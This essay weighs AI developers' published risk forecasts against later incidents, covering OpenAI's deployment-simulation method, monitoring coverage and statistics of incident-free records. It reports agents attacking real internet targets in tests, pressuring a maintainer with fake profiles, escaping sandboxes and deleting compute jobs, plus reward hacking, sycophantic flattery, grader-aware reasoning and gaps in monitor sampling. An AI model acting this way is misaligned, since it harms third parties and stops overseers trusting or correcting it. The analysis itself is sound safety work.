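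The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4. A judge model was given a real continuation and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with everything included, about what guessing would produce. This shows that the simulated sessions look realistic to one judge, which the researchers had also used while tuning the simulator, but not that forecasts for agents are accurate.

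### Finding failures that nobody had listed

A developer cannot forecast the rate of a failure it hasn't thought of, so the third step is to search for new failures. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in these ChatGPT deployments. Their auditor found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. But this is one example, and it was a common failure that the researchers already knew was there.

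For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's researchers registered a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and their auditor found none in the real conversations. The threshold comes from the sample size. A failure at that rate would turn up about 20 times in 700,000 replies, with only a 0.5% chance of turning up fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of failure, which brings the total chance of missing at least one to 5%.

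All of this assumes that the auditor notices every kind of failure that occurs at least ten times, which nobody has shown. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI judges look for conversations in which users became unhappier and work out what the model had done wrong. Newer judges found more of the real problems, so the older ones had been missing some. Her approach also depends on how users react, and a simulated conversation ends before the user can react to the new reply, so some failures may be easier to find after release.

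The simulation seems to solve the problem of models recognising tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from a test or from real use, it picked "test" for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of conversations in each group of ordinary tests. The researchers also found reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want, in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones, but in 76% of the tests for cheating.

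### Repeating the study with public conversations

Outsiders cannot run this study because OpenAI's conversations with users are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who had free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to let others publish what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates in 19 categories with those in real use.

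The forecasts were rougher but still useful. About 95% of them were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For the three models in the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. WildChat also predicted which of two models would have the higher rate of a given failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With WildChat, GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at about the real rate, although nobody in 2023 could have been talking to a model that did this.

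Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although forecasts of concealed uncertainty got about three times worse. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six failures most closely connected with agents and tools as for the rest. This is not surprising, since two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% contained only a greeting.

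WildChat is public, so it also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge replies from 15 models made by four developers. For the 11 models in both comparisons, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll admit that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same order with a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

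An outsider can use WildChat to forecast how often OpenAI's models will fail in ChatGPT. But only OpenAI can count the actual failures, so the outsider must rely on OpenAI to score the forecast.

### What OpenAI has published since GPT-5.4

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a forum post with the same title as the study, OpenAI's researchers argued that "safety evals should be forecasts with post-release scorecards". The company's system cards contain the forecasts, but the scorecards have been harder to produce.

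The GPT-5.4 card forecasts rates for 11 kinds of disallowed content, and the later study reports the real rates for the same 11. Ten of the real rates were higher than forecast. For example, the rate for sexual content was 110 per 100,000 against a forecast of 47, and the rate for hate was 39 against a forecast of 20. OpenAI had expected the real rates to be lower than the forecasts, because its other safeguards would stop some of the bad replies. But the two documents also give different rates of sexual content for GPT-5.2, about 60 in the card and 89 in the study. OpenAI therefore probably measured differently the second time, which may explain some of the apparent error.

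OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published on 23 April 2026, forecast failure rates for GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.4's conversations. OpenAI called the method "still experimental", showed how simulated GPT-5.4 replies differed from real ones, and acknowledged that these biases were sometimes significant.

OpenAI did not score the GPT-5.5 forecasts in its next card, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July. The company wrote that its simulation had changed too much for a fair check of its earlier estimates of disallowed content, and promised to make such checks a priority in future.

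OpenAI forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version of the next model. But when it simulated both models in the new way, it reported no significant difference in harassment between them. Most of the sixfold drop therefore seems to come from the change in measurement rather than from the models.

The fifth step of the method was meant to prevent this by requiring the developer to run the same graders after release. To do that, OpenAI has to keep a working copy of the old measurement system until it has scored the old forecasts. It can improve the system for the next model in the meantime.

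The GPT-5.6 card contains two improvements. First, OpenAI compared one simulation with another, so any bias the two share should mostly cancel out. The benefit is uncertain, because on the nine GPT-5.4 categories with both simulated rates available, this correction would have improved about as many forecasts as it worsened. Second, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and found a median error of a factor of 1.2, which suggests that the environment has become more realistic.

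From these simulations, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health, with no other significant changes. These predictions are clear enough to score. But OpenAI accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category and did not adjust for testing several at once. If none of ten categories had really changed, there would still be one false alarm on average.

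### Limits of the method

The same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so the score measures how well OpenAI can predict its grader's decisions. If the grader misses half of all lies, in simulated and real conversations alike, the forecast can still get a perfect score. OpenAI says it validated the graders, but a company could more easily get a good record by using a lenient grader and never changing it. An outside check of a sample of the grader's decisions would help detect this.

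For several kinds of deception, the grader also has to read the model's reasoning. A false statement in a reply may be a mistake, so it counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model didn't believe it. If models reason less openly, the measured rate of fabrication could fall while the true rate rises. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The AI news site Transformer quoted Tomek Korbak, one of the simulation study's lead authors, as "deeply worried" by the trend.

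Old conversations cannot show what people will do with abilities that the old model lacked. Nobody asked GPT-5.2 to do a job it obviously couldn't do, so the sample lacks such requests, and a more capable model may be most dangerous when it answers them. Williams and colleagues warn that their results provide little evidence about sudden jumps in what models can do. They also regenerated only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not improve their estimates of ordinary failures in chat, but an agent's mistakes can build up over hours of work.

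Finally, the method cannot measure failures too rare to appear in the sample. In its experiments, OpenAI puts this limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but a popular chatbot would produce it repeatedly. Researchers are working on ways to estimate such rates from smaller samples, but OpenAI still relies on deliberately difficult tests to look for the rarest and most serious failures.

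## Published assessments set beside later incidents

OpenAI could score its forecasts for GPT-5.4 because ordinary failures are common enough to count. Serious failures are rarer, and nobody can compare one with an earlier assessment until someone finds it. In the cases below, finding the failure took from a few days to most of a year.

### How failures become known

Users notice some failures themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and people complained within days that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything they said.

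Other failures are discovered through the damage they cause. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, which Anthropic was not monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic learned of the problem through the deletion, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

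Companies sometimes learn of an incident from an outsider. After one such tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had been using models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that the access had been open for several weeks and that Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it.

Outside testers also find failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in late July 2026. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. AISI disclosed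 this on 4 August, about a week after the runs.

Developers also monitor their own models. In a threat intelligence report published in September, Anthropic (2026) described people it had observed abusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. But monitoring often covers only a sample of what a model does. According to the August commentary, the test incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July all happened in a category of traffic where its monitor read only 0.2%. Such a monitor has a 1 in 500 chance of reading a single harmful response. If the harm is spread over 100 responses and the monitor samples each one independently, it has about an 18% chance of reading at least one of them.

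Developers can find what monitoring missed by reviewing old logs, as Anthropic did in July when it reviewed about 141,000 test runs. But Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) that this review had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. It came across them in August while assembling records for METR, and found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real system in January, three months before what the company had believed was the earliest case.

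Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The incident rate in these searches also depends heavily on the denominator. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The first figure is a better guide to how often a model does harm when it has the opportunity, because most of the larger set showed no sign of internet access.

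Incident databases collect failures from many companies. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies mainly on press reports, so it covers events that journalists can see, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice, better than events inside a company's test environment.

### Why a careful developer can look worse

The number of incidents on the public record depends on three things:

public incidents = actual incidents × share found × share of those disclosed

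Two imaginary labs show what can go wrong when someone compares developers by the first number alone:

| | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 10 | 40 |
| Share found | 80% | 25% |
| Share of those disclosed | 100% | 50% |
| Public incidents | 8 | 5 |

The careless lab has four times as many incidents and the better public record.

The same bias affects comparisons over time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, announced that the company had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published less than six weeks later, disclosed a number of less serious failures. In some cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it accessed data that should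 have required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. Anthropic may simply have been looking harder by the autumn, so a rise in monthly disclosures would not by itself show that Claude was behaving worse.

Disclosures also come in clusters, because one company's disclosure can prompt another to search for incidents of its own. Anthropic began its July review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment. The Office of Rep. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. If OpenAI had not disclosed the escape, both companies might have had fewer incidents on record that summer.

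Even a company that discloses a lot leaves things out. Mythos 5 reviewed the draft of the August risk report with access to internal documents and messages. Its review objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents about how well its models were aligned. Anthropic published the objection but kept the incident redacted.

Developers could make their incident counts easier to compare by publishing how thoroughly they searched. Better still, they could measure how well the search works by planting fake incidents in the logs. If a search finds 15 of 20 planted incidents, or 75%, and also finds four real ones, a rough estimate of the real total is 4 / 0.75, or about five. Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents the company now knows about. Its second search found all four, but this is a weak test because the company already knew what those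 incidents looked like.

Laws that require companies to report serious incidents can increase the share of incidents that companies disclose. They do less to increase the share that companies find, and might lower it if a company would rather not know.

### Comparing 460,000 model cards with recorded incidents

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by comparing kinds of harm instead of companies, as Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) did in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They analysed nearly 460,000 model cards, the short descriptions that developers post with their models on Hugging Face. They extracted about 3,000 distinct mentions of risk and compared them with a catalogue of risks identified by researchers and with events in the AI Incident Database.

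Developers mostly wrote about technical problems such as bias and safety, while researchers focused more on effects on society. Both groups gave little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common among the recorded incidents.

If criminals often use AI for fraud and hardly any developer mentions it, developers as a group probably think too little about what people will do with their models. Most cards also seem to have had nothing new to add about risk, since there were only 3,000 distinct mentions, or one for about every 150 cards.

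However, the study can't show whether any particular card was right, because it compares categories of risk with categories of incident and doesn't track what happened to each model. Many cards on Hugging Face describe small models that few people use, while news stories tend to be about large companies' products. A hobbyist's card for a model that labels bird photographs, for example, can reasonably leave out fraud. Journalists may also report fraud more readily than subtler harms, which would make it look more common than it is.

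Judging whether a developer's own assessment held up means matching individual claims with individual events.

### Coding the cases

A fair comparison needs the same information about every case: what the developer claimed and when, what happened, and when it became known. Each case then gets one of four verdicts:

- Foreseen and rated fairly: the developer described this kind of failure, and the event is about what its rating would lead a reader to expect.
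- Foreseen, but rated too low: the developer described it, but the event would be surprising if the rating were right, or the developer later raised the rating for the same situation.
- Not foreseen: the developer did not describe this kind of failure.
- Cannot be attributed: the event does not bear on the claim, or nobody can establish what caused it.

The developer's wording at the time decides what the claim was. Two people should code each case separately, because some of these judgements are close. Five cases come out as follows:

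| What the developer claimed | What happened | When it became known | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026: the risk from known chemical and biological weapons is "very low but not negligible" | Contractors used models without biological filters from May 2025 to April 2026 | Disclosed in August 2026 | Not foreseen |
| Anthropic, June 2026: the alignment risk from Mythos 5 is "very low" | Mythos 5 acted against real organisations during tests | July and August 2026 | Foreseen, but rated too low |
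| Anthropic, April 2026: its errors are not a significant safety risk yet, but more capable models will need more rigour | Gaps in testing and monitoring let several models reach real systems | July to September 2026 | Foreseen and rated fairly for later models, rated too low for earlier ones |
| Anthropic, February 2026: monitoring helps to keep the sabotage risk very low | An unmonitored agent deleted many computing jobs | Noticed from the damage, disclosed in August 2026 | Cannot be attributed |
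| OpenAI, August 2024: users may come to rely emotionally on GPT-4o | An update made GPT-4o flatter its users | Within days, in April 2025 | Not foreseen |

A different coder could reasonably dispute at least three of these verdicts.

### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic based its February rating for known weapons partly on its biological filters. But from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concluded that many vendors could not have screened out even an attacker with basic training.

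The setting that turned the filters off also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. To find out whether anyone had misused the models, Anthropic had to go back to the transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent, with these results:

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | – |
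| From red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave on purpose | 378 | Read a random sample of 30 |
| Others | 62 | Read all of them |
| Total | 1,197 | |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served both harmful and legitimate purposes. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

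That is probably right, but the red-teaming transcripts are a weak point. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, where requests for dangerous information would have looked normal. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 flagged ones, finding nothing concerning in them is consistent with up to about 35 concerning transcripts among the 378, at 95% confidence. Reading the other 348 would have settled the question with little effort.

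In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. This is the clearest case of a developer correcting a published rating, and it involved no known harm. Because no attack occurred, the original rating would have scored better than the corrected one, but Anthropic was still right to change it because the original assumed that the filters were on, and for 50,000 people they were off. Finding a false premise can discredit an assessment long before the predicted harm has had time to happen, and outsiders can often check premises more easily than forecasts of catastrophe.

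The case also shows the danger of scoring only what is easy to score. Anthropic's forecast about public jailbreaks had scored well, but the contractors did not need a jailbreak. Zvi concludes that when someone gets past Anthropic's filters, there is a good chance they did it by going around them.

The verdict is "not foreseen" because Anthropic admitted that in February it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Foreseeing a general danger isn't enough, since almost nothing would then count as unforeseen. Anthropic had arguably foreseen the general danger of someone getting unfiltered access, because it had considered the exemptions it gives to trusted customers. It now thinks similar gaps it doesn't know about are more likely, which seems right.

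### The misalignment rating

The rating for misaligned models has the longest history of any in Anthropic's reports. Here, a misaligned model is roughly one whose own processing leads it to act in ways its developers would find clearly objectionable.

| Date | Rating |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 (Mythos Preview) | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
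| June 2026 (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | Very low |
| August 2026 | Low |

The August report covered Anthropic's models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic cited the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests as its reason for the higher rating, but wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". According to Mythos 5's review of the draft, senior people at the company had argued both for and against the change.

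It may look inconsistent to raise a rating while standing by the arguments for the lower one, but it can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% if Anthropic's arguments are sound and 5% if they contain a serious mistake. If the company thinks there is a 5% chance of a serious mistake, the overall risk is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.35%.

If the incidents raise the chance of a mistake to 20%, the overall risk becomes

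0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.08%.

The risk has tripled, although Anthropic's arguments still imply a risk of 0.1% if they are sound. Anthropic's monitoring failed to notice four incidents, which is a good reason to trust those arguments less.

Zvi thinks the arguments never supported a rating of "very low". Anthropic assessed deliberately engineered misalignment separately and rated that risk "low". The total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so if the terms mean the same thing throughout, the overall rating must be at least "low". Zvi would have been inclined to call the risk medium.

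Outside reviewers who see only a developer's risk report can find weak arguments in it, but not incidents the developer missed. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that section for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to motivated reasoning and recklessness, both of which it had already described in earlier system cards. In one incident, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The test was partly to blame, since the model had been told that it had no internet access and, in one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

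Anthropic also suspected that flawed training tasks were part of the cause, because a model that can get high scores by cheating may learn to pursue a score by any means. In April it had stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of them. After the incidents, it deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

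So the company knew about the behaviour and one likely cause, but did not foresee where the behaviour would do harm. It had focused its monitoring on its own coding agents and, by its own account, overlooked tests, especially those built by outside partners.

Anthropic rated Mythos 5 "very low" in June and gave a higher rating in August to a group of models in which Mythos 5 was one of the two strongest. This supports a verdict of "rated too low". The verdict could also be "cannot be attributed", because the rating was about catastrophes and none occurred, the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and the August rating also covered Model 2. The evidence slightly favours "rated too low", because Anthropic's stated reason for the higher rating was how models behaved in these tests, not the addition of Model 2.

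### A warning about rigour

In April, Anthropic warned that its standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models, and that was a better prediction. Anthropic did not believe that the errors that prompted the warning posed significant safety risks "for a model at this capability level".

In July, the assessment seemed to have been right. Mythos 5 was more capable than Mythos Preview, and exactly the kind of errors the assessment described had let Mythos 5 reach real systems. A coder classifying the assessment in August would have had good grounds to label it "foreseen and rated fairly".

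Anthropic later found the January incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, a less capable model than Mythos Preview. The standard of rigour had therefore already been too low for a weaker model three months before Anthropic wrote that the errors did not yet matter much. Its reassurance about existing models now looks doubtful, though its warning about future models still looks sound.

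The January incident is also relevant to the February sabotage rating, which mainly concerned Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the rating in March, relying partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. That observation was true, since the January incident happened in a test. But neither Anthropic nor METR knew about the incident at the time, and knowing about it would probably have made some difference.

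Anthropic has made other errors of the kind it warned about. It tries not to reward or punish a model for its private reasoning during training, because that could teach the model to hide what it is thinking. In August it disclosed that by mistake some training had exposed this reasoning to grading:

| Model | Share of training episodes affected |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
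| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

Anthropic admitted that it had believed it had removed almost all the causes, then discovered more. It could score beliefs like this by stating, after each repair, the probability that a full review will find another leak within six months. If it has been wrong several times, it should know that its first answer is usually too optimistic.

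### Incidents that cannot be attributed

Anthropic thinks the agent that deleted the computing jobs meant to delete only its own. The company can't confirm this because it had no monitoring record of what the agent was doing. The event has little to do with sabotage if this explanation is right, but it may be the most direct evidence against the sabotage rating if the explanation is wrong. The missing record was itself a failure, though a coder cannot use it to decide what the agent intended.

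The Hugging Face incident raises a different difficulty because it happened during a test without OpenAI's production safeguards. Developers usually rate a released model on the assumption that its safeguards are on, so an incident without them does not directly test the rating. It does test the assumption that a sealed environment will contain a model whose safeguards are off, as they are likely to be in tests before release. A developer that wants to be judged on that assumption has to publish it first.

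The wording of a threat model also affects which harms count against a developer's risk rating. Zvi argues that much of the harm in the events leading up to the Hugging Face incident was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process. Anthropic's description of misalignment focuses on intentional harm and leaves out honest mistakes. If the same events had happened at Anthropic, some of the damage might not have counted against its misalignment rating, even though the victims would have been harmed just as much.

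### GPT-4o and emotional reliance

In its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI warned that people might come to rely emotionally on the model, which could hold spoken conversations. Testers had used language that suggested they were forming a bond with it, such as "This is our last day together". These cases looked harmless to OpenAI, but it thought it should study the effects over longer periods.

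On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company's tests had looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

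The 2024 warning was about users becoming attached to a model with a human-like voice, whereas the 2025 failure was a change in how the model answered, which harmed even people who felt no attachment. A generous coder could still call the failure foreseen, because a model that agrees with everything may be especially likely to make lonely people depend on it. OpenAI had also given no probability or rating for emotional reliance, so there is no estimate to judge as too low.

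Comparing old warnings to later incidents is generally difficult because system cards now contain so many warnings that a sympathetic reader can find one that resembles almost any incident. One way to test a match is to give coders a list that mixes the real warnings with warnings about other models, without telling them which is which. If they match an incident to the wrong model's warnings almost as often as to the right one's, the match is little evidence that the developer predicted the incident.

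### Two ratings raised, or three?

Accounts of the August report differ on how many of Anthropic's four ratings went up. Axios reported an increase for misalignment. The August commentary listed two increases, for misalignment and known weapons, and described the automated research rating as unchanged at "low". But METR's review of the February report listed that rating as "very low", so "low" in August would be a third increase.

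| Threat model | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | "Very low" in one place, "low for the time being" in another | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible, later corrected to low | Low |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

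Readers who noticed one of the two February phrases for automated research saw an increase, and those who noticed the other saw no change.

Another dispute concerns whether automation has doubled the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic treats as an early-warning threshold. In August, Anthropic reported that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

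If METR's suspicion is correct, Anthropic rated the risk fairly but got the threshold wrong. A study of Anthropic's record would have to score these two claims separately. Otherwise, the person scoring them could count only the one that supported their preferred conclusion.

### Starting from claims instead of incidents

The cases in the coding table were all included because something went wrong, so they can show how assessments fail but not how often. Most of them also come from one company, which publishes unusually detailed accounts of its own failures. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards.

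A fair study would first list every risk claim that developers published in a given period, including forgotten ones. It would set a date for checking each claim, perhaps a year after publication, and then look for evidence for and against it.

Even then, the uneven search for failures would distort the result. Suppose the list has 100 claims. Investigators look closely at 20 and find four wrong. Nobody looks hard at the other 80, but one turns out to be wrong anyway.

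| Method | Claims found to be wrong | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start from known failures | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Count unchecked claims as correct | 5 of 100 | 5% |
| Use only the claims that investigators checked closely | 4 of 20 | 20% |

The first method is useless. The second is too favourable, because some of the 80 unchecked claims are probably wrong too. The third is too harsh if the investigators chose the 20 claims that looked most suspicious. Medical researchers have the same problem, which they call verification bias, when only patients with worrying results get the definitive test.

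Choosing the 20 claims at random would remove the bias, but the estimate would still be uncertain. If four of the 20 claims failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 42%. Checking 100 random claims and finding 20 failures would narrow that range to roughly 13% to 29%.

Investigators would need access to logs, and even then they could not settle some claims. They could check within weeks whether a filter was running on every platform, but if the claims drawn for checking included one that no model had helped a secret weapons programme, they would probably have to record the answer as unknown.

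## What a history without catastrophe says about the next model

As far as anyone knows, no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that developers' risk reports describe. This is some evidence that the risk is low, but weaker evidence than it appears to be.

Suppose a company has released ten models without a catastrophe. If each release carried a 1% risk, the chance of this record is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. If each carried a 0.1% risk, the chance is 0.990. So the record is only about 1.09 times as likely under the lower figure. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a 52% chance.

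Ten releases without a catastrophe are stronger evidence against large risks than against small ones. If each release had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, a company would complete ten without one only 11% of the time. If the chance were 0.1%, it would do so 99% of the time, so the record favours 0.1% over 20% by a factor of about nine.

### The rule of three

Statisticians have a shortcut for records like this. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*. The bound is the highest probability at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance:

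(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and for small *p* that means *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After ten releases without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 30% on the risk per release, and the exact limit is 26%. To support a limit of 0.1%, a company would need about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe, which would take 300 years at ten a year. The releases would also have to be comparable. Ten years of safe chatbots would provide little evidence about the safety of an agent that works alone for days.

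Makers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty. Kalra and Paddock at RAND, an American research organisation, calculated that a maker would have to drive a car 275 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it causes only about one death per 100 million miles. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who cited the calculation in a 2021 talk, noted that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour.

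Counting smaller units, such as conversations, gives an AI developer more trials but doesn't solve this problem, because the next model will go through more of them too. If a popular model has three billion conversations without a catastrophe, the upper bound is one in a billion per conversation. But if the next model also has three billion conversations, that bound allows for three catastrophes.

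Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived a similar limit for computer programs. Take a program that fails at a constant but unknown rate and has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For someone who knows nothing else about the rate, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

So a program that has run without failing has a 50% chance of failing before it has run for that long again. The most often quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Someone relying on testing alone would have to watch a program run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years, to get even odds that it would run for a billion more without failing.

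Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone confident of such reliability must have had strong grounds for confidence before the test began. For an AI developer, the obvious grounds are what it knows about its earlier models.

### Anthropic's continuity argument

A continuity argument infers that a new model is probably safe because similar earlier models showed no serious problems in use. In February 2026 Anthropic used one for Claude Opus 4.6, as part of its case that the risk of sabotage was very low. The argument was about "coherent" misaligned goals, meaning harmful aims that a model pursues consistently across many situations. It has four steps:

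1. People had used earlier models widely, including Claude Opus 4.5, and sometimes for high-stakes work.
2. If any of those models had been consistently pursuing harmful goals, Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs.
3. It had seen none, so its way of training models tends to produce models without such goals.
4. Opus 4.6 resembled Opus 4.5 in its training and capabilities, so it very probably had no such goals either.

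Looking for smaller suspicious acts is better than counting catastrophes, because a model with harmful goals would probably do many such things before it caused a disaster. How much better depends on how likely Anthropic was to notice them. Say there is a 5% chance that Anthropic's training produces harmful goals, and that a model with such goals would get through a period of use unnoticed 10% of the time. If Anthropic notices nothing suspicious in that period, the chance that the model has harmful goals drops to about 0.5%. If such a model would go unnoticed 60% of the time, the chance drops only to about 3%.

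Anthropic had some reason to think it would notice serious misalignment in its models. It estimated that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers were looking for it at any given time. For more than 90% of its employees, an automated supervisor checked at least a tenth of Claude's code edits and commands. The supervisor raised about 10,000 flags a week, and after more automated filtering a researcher read about 20 of the transcripts. Opus 4.5 had also been bad at subtle scheming when testers tried to elicit it.

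Anthropic called this "not a fully general form of argument". It works only if the developer has experience of a model with similar training, if that model was not dramatically less capable than the new one, and if people who looked hard for early warning signs found nothing significant. Anthropic also described two ways it could fail even then. Someone could poison the training data, which might change a model's goals even if nothing else about its training had changed. Or a model could do nothing noticeable for months to avoid getting caught. Anthropic thought the second was very unlikely without intermediate failures that would reveal the danger.

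The January intrusion by an early version of Opus 4.6 bears on the second step, because Anthropic published the argument before learning of the intrusion. The incident does not refute the conclusion, since Anthropic does not attribute it to hidden goals. But Anthropic missed a conspicuous act by a model that wasn't trying very hard to hide, so the chance of missing something subtler must have been higher than the company believed in February.

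### Why Mythos Preview got less credit

Two months later, Anthropic gave the continuity argument less weight for Claude Mythos Preview, because the new model was further ahead of Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been of their predecessors. Some of the supporting evidence also came from models no more capable than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had tried to make these models misaligned on purpose, and had found that small changes to its normal training did not easily produce consistent or subtle misalignment. It was much less confident that this finding applied to Mythos Preview. It still thought the argument provided some evidence, though it redacted part of this passage.

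In February, Anthropic listed circumstances that would cast doubt on its assessment. One was a new model whose reasoning had improved by as much as leading models gained in three months of early 2025. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the company's own trend, so it very probably met that condition. The list worked, since Anthropic did write a new assessment.

The April report has no such list. Under the heading "Observations that could change our risk assessment", Anthropic wrote that alignment is very sensitive to the details of a model's final training, and that many findings could make the assessment inapplicable to a near-future model. It expected to redo the analysis for any training run that could plausibly change the result. That may be sensible, but without a list, outsiders must rely on Anthropic to decide which training runs those are.

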